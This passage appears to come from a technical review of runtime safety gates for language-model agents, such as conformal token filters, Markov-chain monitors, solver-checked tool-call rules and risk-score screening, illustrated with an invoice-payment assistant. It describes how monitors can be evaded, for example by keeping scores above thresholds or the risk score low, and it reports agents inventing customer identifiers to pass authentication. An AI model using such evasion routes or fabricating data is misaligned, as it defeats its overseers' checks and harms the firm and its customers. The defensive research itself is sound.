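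The next safe reply's minimum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so there is a 5% chance that it lands among the lowest five and the filter interferes with the reply. With $n$ calibration replies and a target of $\alpha$, the rule allows at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$ of their minimums to fall below the threshold. A better probe allows a higher threshold, which catches more bad replies for the same number of false interventions, but the guarantee stays the same.

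The argument requires the new reply to be exchangeable with the calibration replies, meaning that every ordering of the 100 replies is equally likely. This is true if they all come independently from the same mix of prompts, the same model and the same sampling settings. It stops being true if the firm updates the model, rewrites its instructions or starts using the assistant for a new kind of work.

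The procedure also needs an error that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. False interventions meet this condition, because a higher threshold can only add to them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the error rate can exceed the target by almost any amount. An operator therefore can't simply reuse the procedure to cap the share of unsafe replies. Changing the threshold changes what the model writes, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the expected loss may then go up or down.

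The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future replies, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With the roughly 860 safe replies that Einbinder and colleagues had for HH-RLHF, the true rate would usually be between 3.5% and 6.5%. The 5% is also an average over topics, so if 5% of a hospital assistant's safe replies answered nurses' questions about overdoses, the gate could disturb every one of them and still meet its target.

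### What the filter costs in practice

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small open-weight models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of these prompts ask for something harmful. The false intervention rate stayed close to its target throughout. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of replies were harmless without the gate.

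| Target for false interventions | Harmless replies | Replies left unchanged | Replies that used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 13% | 68% |

The gate made replies safer only when it was allowed to change a large share of the safe ones. It changed more than half of all replies to raise harmlessness from 84% to 93.5%. With a target of changing 5% of safe replies, which is closer to what an operator would want, it produced no measurable gain. On BeaverTails, it produced no clear gain even at 25%.

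The probe doesn't seem to be the reason. At the 5% target, the gate changed about 17 replies in 100. About four of those would have been safe anyway (5% of the 84 safe replies), so the other 13 were among the 16 that would have been unsafe. The gate therefore changed most of the unsafe replies, but the new versions were usually unsafe too.

A low threshold could explain this. For a target of 5%, the formula for exact probabilities gives a threshold of about 0.21 on this dataset. A reply whose probability of a safe ending stays just above 0.21 passes every check, although it is almost four times as likely to end badly as to end well.

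These estimates are rough because the harmlessness figures have a standard error of nearly three points. They still suggest that stopping would have prevented more harm than redrawing, with the same number of false interventions. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a gate that stops instead of redrawing. It checks a random 20% of the decoding steps and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the text so far looks harmful. But a false alarm then deprives the user of the whole answer, whereas redrawing a token may change the wording only slightly.

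The change can make a reply less safe, though. In one published example, at the 5% target, the base model refused to explain how to make a crack pipe. The filter replaced an early token in that reply, and the new reply described how people make crack pipes.

### Comparison with other methods

The tests compared value filtering with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which accepts or rejects each token at random with a probability that depends on its score. Those three methods all used the same probe. At similar levels of safety, value-filtered replies were much closer in meaning to the base model's than the other methods' replies were. They were also about as helpful or slightly more helpful, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where they had no advantage.

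The other methods changed every reply, but steering may not be the only reason. Controlled decoding draws 40 tokens and then selects among them, so it would probably produce a different reply even at $\lambda = 0$, just as the base model would if sampled again. Some of the difference in similarity is therefore due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest form of controlled decoding, because Einbinder and colleagues tested only the token-by-token version. Mudgal and colleagues found that this version did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. A blockwise version, which generates several continuations of up to 32 tokens, scores each and keeps the best, worked much better. Choosing the best of several complete replies worked better still.

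The helpfulness scores also need care, because the judge is instructed to count any refusal as unhelpful, even if the user has asked how to commit a crime. A gate that leads the model to refuse harmful requests more often will therefore lower its helpfulness score.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the theory about errors by adding random noise to the probe's estimates. The largest noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates. The table gives the share of harmless replies.

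| Dataset | No gate | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Across three datasets and five noise levels, the filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. This shows that the filter still works with a bad probe, but is weak evidence that it is less sensitive to errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the most severe noise reduced safety more for the filter than for controlled decoding.

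The two methods also ran at unequal settings. The filter's targets allowed it to disturb 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies on the three datasets, in the order of the table. Controlled decoding ran at its weakest setting, $\lambda = 0.2$, which hardly changes the base model. Einbinder and colleagues chose these values to give both methods a similar target compliance probability, as the theory requires. A comparison at equal rates of false intervention would be more useful to an operator.

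### One model as teacher, judge and subject

Llama-3.1-8B labelled the probe's training data, judged the results and was one of the three models tested. If it mislabels some kind of harmful reply as safe, the probe learns the same mistake, the filter steers towards such replies, and the final score goes up. Einbinder and colleagues' own labels matched the judge's on 256 of 280 replies (91%), but they had revised the judge's instructions to improve that agreement. The 9% disagreement is about as large as the gain in harmlessness on HH-RLHF, so an independent judge might have found a noticeably different gain.

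The datasets contain only chat prompts. No model could call a tool, read a hostile document or send money, so the results don't show whether a probe could estimate the probability that a half-written payment order will break the firm's rules. The method could in principle apply to tool calls, but training and calibration would need replies from the assistant's own work, labelled for compliance with the firm's policy rather than for general harm.

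### When an attacker shifts the data

Calibration assumes that future replies resemble past ones, but an attacker tries to make them different. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well hidden-state probes detect harmful prompts from a source absent from their training data. The probes were about 99% accurate on familiar data. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts, depending on the model and the training data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 8% to 42%.

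The probes had mostly learned typical phrasing and alarming words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). These probes were simpler than the one in value-filtered decoding and read only the prompt, so the figures do not apply directly to it, but a probe trained on hidden states and a few thousand prompts could easily have the same weakness.

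A shift towards unfamiliar but harmless text breaks the guarantee on false interventions. If half of the safe replies on a new kind of task fall below the threshold, the gate intervenes in half of them, whatever the target rate was. An attacker could deliberately cause this by filling a document with alarming words, so that ordinary replies about it fail the check. The operator would at least see the number of interventions rise.

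Missed violations are harder to detect. Calibration uses only safe replies, so it does not limit how many harmful ones pass, even on familiar data. If a swindler words an invoice so that the probe's estimate stays above $c$ while the assistant promises the money, every token passes. The false intervention rate on the firm's other mail stays at 5%, and recalibrating on recent safe replies would not reveal the problem.

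## Predicting violations over an agent's whole run

A token-level filter estimates the compliance probability of one reply from its tokens. An agent can break a rule over many steps that each look ordinary, so a gate may also need to estimate the compliance probability of the whole run from the agent's sequence of actions. The fraud detector with 42 features estimated something similar using decision trees. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a Markov chain fitted to records of the agent's past runs.

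### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones. A program then turns each recorded run into a sequence of states and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so this transition has a probability of about 17%.

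Some possible transitions may never occur in the records. To avoid treating them as impossible, the program adds one to the count of every transition that the expert allows:

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of moves from $i$ to any state, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$.

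While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, so a higher $\theta$ makes the gate stricter.

### The invoice assistant as a chain

Suppose the small firm's assistant can be in one of five states while it handles the morning's mail. The table gives illustrative probabilities for its next step.

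| State | Next step |
|---|---|
| Reading mail | Opens a stranger's invoice 0.2, finishes safely 0.8 |
| Invoice open | Returns to the mail 0.5, drafts a payment 0.3, finishes safely 0.2 |
| Payment drafted | Sends the money 0.6, returns to the invoice 0.2, finishes safely 0.2 |
| Finished safely | Run over |
| Money sent | Run over, policy broken |

Let $v_R$, $v_I$ and $v_P$ be the probabilities of eventually sending the money from the first three states. Each is the average of the values one step later:

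$$v_R = 0.2\,v_I, \qquad v_I = 0.5\,v_R + 0.3\,v_P, \qquad v_P = 0.6 + 0.2\,v_I.$$

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives $v_I = 0.1\,v_I + 0.18 + 0.06\,v_I$, so $v_I = 0.18/0.84$, or about 21%. Then $v_R$ is about 4% and $v_P$ about 64%. The assistant therefore has a 96% probability of staying safe while it reads the mail, 79% with the invoice open and 36% once it has drafted a payment.

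With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor intervenes as soon as the assistant opens the invoice. It does so in 200 of 1,000 runs, but only 43 of those would have ended in a payment. With $\theta = 0.7$, the monitor waits for a draft and intervenes in 67 runs, including the same 43. Waiting is better here because every payment needs a draft first, and the monitor can still stop the payment at that point. Intervening earlier is worth the extra false interventions only if the monitor could no longer prevent the harm at the last step before it.

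The chain also needs a state for finishing safely. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) model office agents with a chain whose only permanent state is a violation, and conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from leaving out the end of the task. Only four of their 90 system administration runs contained a violation. Their monitor avoids the problem by calculating the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. In the invoice example, the probability of sending the money within two steps of opening the invoice is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%.

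### What the statistical guarantee assumes

Wang and Wei prove that, with enough recorded runs, the learned probability of staying safe is close to the true one:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{safe}}| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the collected runs have at least a 95% chance of giving an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An error of that size could still change a decision. If the true value with the invoice open is 0.79, an estimate of 0.69 would fall below a threshold of 0.7 and trigger the monitor.

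They calculate that this guarantee needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks. For driving, a weaker version that treats unseen transitions as impossible needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. They used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee does not cover any of the monitors they tested. In the invoice example, 30 runs would contain only about two drafted payments. The formula above would give a 3/5 probability of sending the money if both led to a transfer, and 1/5 if neither did.

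The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the assistant is more likely to pay after a second reminder, but no state records reminders. The chain then gives the same probability of payment however many reminders were sent, and collecting more runs would not fix this. Dhodapkar and Pishori's statistical test rejected the assumption for their office agents. Using the last three states instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75% to 84%. However, a monitor that used the last two states had the same detection and false alarm rates as one that used only the present state.

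Finally, new runs have to resemble the recorded ones, as with the calibration of value-filtered decoding. A more persuasive swindler, for example, could change the transition probabilities.

### Early warnings and their cost

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
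|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of unsafe runs, but it also stopped more than four in five of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. The warning balanced safety and task completion much better, because it let the agent change its plan and carry on. It was safer and less disruptive than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. But the agent could ignore the warning, and about one run in seven still ended unsafely.

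The other tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. It gave its earliest warning, 38.7 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised false alarms in all the safe test runs. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second before the violation.

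The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds in the household tests. The answer depends only on the current state, so a program can calculate it in advance for every state, like the backward pass in TRACE. A check then takes 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states and less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. In driving, where the monitor also tracks deadlines, it takes about 100 milliseconds. Each extra yes-or-no question can double the number of states, which limits how much detail the chain can include.

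Dhodapkar and Pishori report better detection. On 72 test runs of office and technical tasks, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and flagged four of 34 safe runs. But the type of task may explain nearly all of this performance. In the full data, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the rest. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97% of violations with a false alarm rate of 12%, about the same as the monitor. The labels are also crude. They depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so an email that leaks customer data would get the same label as one with the data removed.

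### A monitor that supplies a safe action

In the household tests, the agent had to work out a safer plan from a warning. Stopping isn't always an option, since a car heading for an obstacle needs someone to steer it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) train one model both to detect danger and to choose the action that avoids it. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use safety filters to override a robot's controls only when necessary.

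The designer defines a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive while the situation $s$ is safe and negative after a failure. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of the agent's present position $z$, as described in text, is the smallest margin along the best possible course of action:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. If $V(z)$ is at least zero, some course of action avoids failure.

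ProbGuard's probability instead describes what the agent is likely to do. Once the assistant has drafted the payment, its probability of staying safe is only 36%, but it can still delete the draft. The safety filter would therefore let it continue and intervene only if it tried to send the money.

In practice, the model learns a score for each action $a$:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

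Here $s'$ and $z'$ describe the situation after the action, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes training stable. Suppose going straight leaves a car three metres from an obstacle, but even the best steering afterwards has a value of −1, meaning a crash. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6, and the filter rejects it because the score is negative. If turning left leaves a margin of two metres and a best later value of 1.5, it scores 1.55. The monitor uses the sign of the score, and the fallback is the action with the highest score.

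Pandya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, by letting it try actions in a simulator and learn from the outcomes, so no one had to label text as safe or unsafe. To write a fallback action, a program adds a multiple of the safety score to the original model's score for each token, much as controlled decoding does.

In the driving test, the agent received a text description of a car's position and chose to steer left, right or straight. The trained model reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given exact positions instead of text reached it in 85.2%. Among the general models given the same task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did best, at 39.5%. However, the trained monitor overestimated its own fallback, rejecting only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not prevent a failure.

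The same filter also improved the success rates of three other language models when it took over only in dangerous situations. A version of Llama Guard retrained for driving had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. Adding a separately trained fallback hardly helped. A useful monitor has to account for how much time its fallback needs, but this one predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened after a crash had become unavoidable.

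The shopping test was much smaller. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items that cost $469.89 in total, and the agent had to remove five of them, including the three most expensive. Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five of the eight starting carts before training and seven after. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

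In a third test, the trained model could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 45% to 64%, but the model's prompt included the correct steering direction, so the test mainly measured how well the model could persuade the driver.

The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent don't have one. A firm would struggle to simulate how scammers respond to its assistant, for example. It could instead write a fallback by hand, such as holding the payment and asking the owner.

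### Temporal rules checked by a solver

If a policy can be written precisely, a gate can enforce it without estimating any probabilities. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGENT-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Under one rule, a shop assistant must successfully look up a customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. For the small firm, a rule could require the owner to approve an account before the agent sends any payment to it.

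The rule language can require one call to come before or after another, and it can require every call of a given kind to meet a condition. These conditions can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls and to the shop's database. The token automata described earlier could not easily do this.

When the model proposes a call, a program adds it to the log of the run and translates the log and the rules into logical formulas. A solver called Z3 then checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. If $\tau$ is the log, $a$ is the proposed call and $\Psi$ stands for the rules, the call may run only if

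$$[\tau, a] \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable, meaning that the two can be true together. An unapproved payment fails this test, because no later action can put an approval before it. If a call fails, an open-weight model goes back to the start of the call and generates another. A hosted model receives the prompt again. If the retries run out, the program records an error and no call runs.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any call that AGENT-C allows. AGENT-C can block forbidden calls but can't force the agent to make a required one. For example, if a file must be closed after use, the agent may open it and then stop. AGENT-C ends such a run in an error state, and the guarantee for complete runs doesn't cover it.

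They tested the system on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. For each setting, they also wrote 17 attacks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and setting | Runs obeying policy, without and with AGENT-C | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
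| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% to 100% | 76.5% to 80.5% | 29.4% to 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% to 100% | 42.0% to 43.5% | 11.8% to 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% to 100% | 71.0% to 73.6% | 3.9% to 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% to 100% | 38.0% to 42.8% | 2.0% to 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% to 100% | 25.5% to 53.3% | 13.7% to 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% to 100% | 17.3% to 35.8% | 5.9% to 0% |

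The proof predicts the 100% result, which mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The gains in completed tasks are more surprising, although part of the increase comes from how completion is defined, because a run without AGENT-C counted as a failure if the agent reached the customer's goal by breaking a rule. With Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

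The guarantee also depends on the log being accurate. In these tests, the customer's consent enters the log through a tool that only records it, so an agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the rule. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in other agents, which invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. AGENT-C's rules can catch invented identifiers by checking them against the database, but the database doesn't show whether a customer consented.

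Someone also has to translate the policy into formal rules, and a solver will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into AGENT-C's language, the results with Qwen3-8B were the same as with hand-written rules. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

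### Forbidding or predicting

The main argument for rules is that an irreversible action should be impossible, not just unlikely. If a gate stops 95% of fraudulent transfers and a swindler makes 20 independent attempts, at least one gets through 64% of the time. A rule that compares the account number with a list of approved accounts stops all 20, however persuasive the messages are. A rule also causes fewer false interventions. In the invoice example, a rule against the transfer itself would stop the same 43 runs as the monitor and let the other 957 continue. A rule needs no recorded runs and works on the first day.

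One argument for prediction is that many harms can't be written as rules. Whether a message is a scam depends on whether its claims are true and what the sender intends, and neither appears in a tool call. This argument only partly supports ProbGuard, because ProbGuard also needs someone to define the unsafe states. ProbGuard still has an advantage because people can often recognise a harm afterwards even if they couldn't have described its warning signs. A firm that knows which past payments were fraudulent can label those runs and estimate what tends to lead to fraud.

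The other argument is that a rule checker can't detect approaching danger. AGENT-C checks whether a compliant ending is possible, not whether it is likely, so it allows every step up to the forbidden one. This works for a bank transfer, which a program can block at the last moment, but not for a car that can no longer brake in time. Blocking tool calls also can't prevent harm from inaction, such as a pot boiling dry while the robot is outside. A designer can add a safety margin to a rule, such as sending the robot back after eight minutes instead of ten. But someone has to know the right margin in advance, and the gate must be able to start actions as well as block them.

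Critics of enforcement also point out that blocking an agent often leaves its task unfinished. Sah and colleagues tested two small models on τ-bench with a language model checking each call against the policy. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. These results don't show that strict rules are to blame, because the checker was a prompted model and the system let the last proposal through after three rejections. AGENT-C, which used a solver and kept searching for a compliant call, raised the share of shop tasks that Qwen3-8B completed from 11% to 42%. Together, the studies suggest that what happens after a block matters as much as the block itself, though they differ in other ways too.

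*MENTOR* (2026) describes a way to make a strict gate more helpful. While the model writes a tool call, a program sets the probability of forbidden tool names and argument values to zero and raises the probability of those that would advance the task. The program follows fixed rules, but a language model first translates the tool calls and results into the events that the rules mention. A wrong translation could let a forbidden call through.

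The evidence for both approaches is limited. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Still, how a policy can fail is a reasonable guide to which gate suits it.

| Policy | Suitable gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay an account the owner has not approved | Rule for each call | The call contains the account number, and the payment may be irreversible |
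| Check a customer's identity before opening an order | Rule for the order of calls | The log shows whether the check succeeded |
| Never leave a stove on unattended for ten minutes | Probabilistic monitor | The violation can happen without any action, so the gate has to act early |
| Avoid collisions | Learned monitor with a fallback | Stopping may be unsafe, and a simulator can provide training data |
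| Do not help a swindler | Risk score trained on labelled cases | Nobody can list all the forbidden actions in advance |

The small firm needs both the first and the last of these gates. A rule can stop every transfer to an unapproved account, but a swindler can still try to persuade the owner to approve one. If the assistant passes on the request with a reassuring summary, it helps the swindler without breaking the payment rule.

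## Joining a context risk score to a token-level gate

The small firm needs a risk score to recognise a swindler and a gate on what its assistant writes and does. This table compares seven systems that could supply these parts.

| Gate | What it scores | When | Scoring model | What happens past the threshold | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues' scam filter | The conversation so far | After each message | Recurrent network or guard model | The assistant takes over if the user agrees | None |
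| Yu and colleagues' fraud detector | The agent's session so far | Before each tool call | Decision trees | The gate restricts the agent or blocks the call | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers | The answer so far | After each token | Fine-tuned language model | The answer stops | None |
| TRACE | Each possible next token | Before each token | HMM and token weights | No threshold: safer tokens become more likely | The look-ahead is exact for the HMM |
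| Ctrl-G | Each possible next token | Before each token | HMM and automaton | No threshold: tokens that rule out compliance get zero probability | Every output obeys the written rule |
| Einbinder and colleagues' value filter | Each sampled token | Before the program keeps it | Probe on hidden states | The program draws another token | A cap on the average share of safe replies disturbed, if new data resemble the calibration data |
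| ProbGuard | The agent's present state | At each step | Markov chain | The monitor stops or warns the agent | Accurate probabilities, but only with more recorded runs than the tests used |

A limited search found no published system that combines a risk score for scams, injections or fraud with a token-level estimate of compliance. The closest is *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which uses a jailbreak risk signal to switch between decoding methods. The combinations below are therefore inferred from their separate components. No experiment has tested them, and their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

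### A risky context and a bad output

Suppose the risk score is calibrated, so that 200 out of every 1,000 messages with a score of 0.2 are attacks. The assistant obeys the policy in 99.9% of its replies to harmless messages and 60% of its replies to attacks. Before it writes anything, the compliance probability is the average of these two rates, weighted by the risk score $r$:

$$C_0 = (1-r)\,C_{\text{benign}} + r\,C_{\text{attack}} = 0.8 \times 0.999 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.92.$$

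A 20% chance of an attack therefore means about an 8% chance of a violation.

The probability that a reply complies with the policy depends as much on the assistant's resistance to attacks as on the risk score. If the assistant complied in 98% of its replies to attacks, this probability would be 0.98 even for a message that was certainly an attack. It would be about the same for a message with a risk of only 0.02 if the assistant complied in 10% of its replies to attacks.

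*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of injection detectors, with separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks. Both kinds put hostile text in the context, but only successful attacks lead to a bad output. A reply that quotes, translates or warns about an injection does not count as a success for the attacker.

The two numbers can also diverge as the assistant writes. Suppose "Thank you, the payment will" opens 60 of the 200 replies to attacks and four of the 800 replies to harmless messages. If 54 of these 64 replies go on to promise the money, the compliance probability falls from 92% before the assistant began to 10/64, or about 16%, after this opening, although the message has not changed. If the reply had opened with "This needs the owner's approval", the compliance probability could have risen to almost 100%.

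Some violations may not show up in the context. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, studied injections that leave the agent's choice of tool alone but change an argument, such as the account number in a legitimate payment. His probes could detect whether the model would follow such an injection once it was writing the argument, but not at any earlier point he examined. For jailbreaks, *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that hidden states during generation revealed the risk more reliably than the prompt did. These findings are a good reason to add a token-level gate to a context score.

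The weighted average also requires a score calibrated for the firm's own mail. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports results for PIGuard, an injection detector whose threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. It caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, a benchmark that includes emails and tables, but missed almost every injection in the output of an agent's tools. Detectors built for agents caught most injections in tool output but missed most of those in BIPIA. The firm therefore can't treat a score of 0.2 as a 20% risk until it has checked the detector on its own mail.

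### Letting the score set the threshold

One way to join the two is to let the risk score set the token gate's threshold. For example, a value filter could use a lenient threshold for ordinary messages and a strict one for risky messages. A firm could buy the two components from different suppliers without having to retrain either.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's safe replies are to high-risk messages. If the gate disturbs 45% of those and 1% of the other safe replies, it disturbs about 1.9% of all safe replies. In tests, value filtering made replies measurably safer only when it could disturb a large share of the safe ones. A good risk score might let the firm get some of that gain without disturbing most replies to ordinary messages.

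The operator would have to calibrate each risk band's threshold on safe replies from that band. The firm has many safe replies to ordinary mail but may have few to high-risk messages, which would make the high-risk threshold imprecise. Einbinder and colleagues suggest dividing a budget for false interventions among several objectives, and the operator could divide one among risk bands in the same way.

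Some jailbreak defences already adapt to each input. AdaSteer, as *TERM* (2026) describes it, measures how strongly the input's hidden state points in directions linked to refusal and harmfulness, and sets how strongly it steers the model accordingly. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a gate with two learned thresholds. The gate leaves low-scoring inputs unchanged, may refuse high-scoring ones, and adds harmless worked examples to the context for those in between. Neither method estimates the compliance probability of a partial reply.

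The threshold could also depend on the position in the reply. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. Looser checks save time, but they made jailbreaks and injections more successful, even when the model did ordinary tasks almost as well. Most of the damage came from the first few tokens, which often determine whether a reply refuses or complies. Stricter checks on the early tokens reduced attack success by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speedup. A joined gate could similarly be strictest at the start of a reply to a risky message.

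The weakness of this design is that an attacker who keeps the risk score low gets the lenient threshold. The firm should therefore choose a lenient threshold that it would accept even without a risk score.

### Giving the score to the compliance estimate

The risk score can instead change the compliance estimate and leave the threshold alone. If $r_t$ is the risk after $t$ tokens, then

$$C(x_{\le t}) = (1-r_t)\,C_{\text{benign}}(x_{\le t}) + r_t\,C_{\text{attack}}(x_{\le t}).$$

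The table applies this to two possible next tokens in a reply about an invoice.

| Next token | Compliance if the message is harmless | Compliance if it is an attack | Estimate at a risk of 0.2 | Estimate at a risk of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| "needs" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the gate allows "will" at the lower risk and removes it at the higher one, while "needs" passes at both. The score has a large effect only on tokens whose outcome depends on whether the message is an attack. Raising the threshold would make the gate stricter for every token.

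A program could do this with two HMMs, one fitted to replies to harmless messages and the other to replies to attacks. After each token, it would multiply the odds of an attack by the token's probability under the attack HMM, divided by its probability under the other. In the earlier example, "Thank you, the payment will" is 60 times as likely in a reply to an attack, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 15:1, which raises the risk from 20% to 94%. The context risk score would also add information about the message that an HMM's hidden state might not retain.

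Alternatively, the firm could train a probe like Einbinder and colleagues' with the risk score as an extra input. The probe would learn from examples how much weight to give the score. However, the firm would need many labelled replies to attacks, and it would have to retrain the probe whenever it changed the detector.

In either version, the gate may count the same risk twice. Dong and colleagues found that a model's hidden states show whether it has read an injection, so a compliance estimate based on those states may already include the risk. If a 20% risk has already lowered the estimate to 0.92, multiplying by 0.8 counts that risk again and gives 0.74, which is too low. Training the probe with the score as an input avoids this, because the probe learns to use only what the score adds to the hidden states.

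### Running the token gate only on risky messages

Token-level gates slow generation, sometimes too much for a chat assistant. An operator could avoid most of the delay by running the gate only when the risk score exceeds a screening threshold.

In the first section's invented example, the classifier scored 150 of 1,000 messages at 0.1 or higher, including 42 of the 50 scams. Suppose the token gate stops 90% of bad replies and disturbs 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that bad replies occur only in response to scams, and that the gate's errors are unrelated to the score.

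| | Gate on every reply | Gate only at a score of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Replies checked | 1,000 | 150 |
| Replies to harmless messages disturbed | 95 | 11 |
| Bad replies stopped | 90% | 76% |

A false alarm from the screening score only adds computation, so the operator can set the screening threshold low. The gate also interferes with far fewer ordinary replies, but it misses every bad reply to a scam when the scam scores below 0.1.

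Several systems, including Anthropic's second-generation classifiers and SIEVE, already use a check that takes little compute to decide when to run one that takes more. Liang and colleagues report that SIEVE used fewer tokens and model calls than two other gates that also adapt during a task. TrajGuard tracks the model's hidden states during generation and calls a separate judge only when they look abnormal. It detected an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of jailbreak and added 5.2 milliseconds per token. A trigger like this could catch a bad reply to a message that looked harmless.

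The main objection to screening is that an attacker can switch off the token gate by getting a low risk score. Russinovich's defence avoids this by skipping the screening and subtracting a fixed direction from the model's hidden states at every token of every tool result. This weakens the model's tendency to treat the text as an instruction. On the two most extensively tested models, the defence reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 67% to 17.5% and from 73% to 18.8%. Across five models, performance on ordinary tasks was 93% to 100% of the undefended level, although it could fall further on tasks that required reasoning over the altered text.

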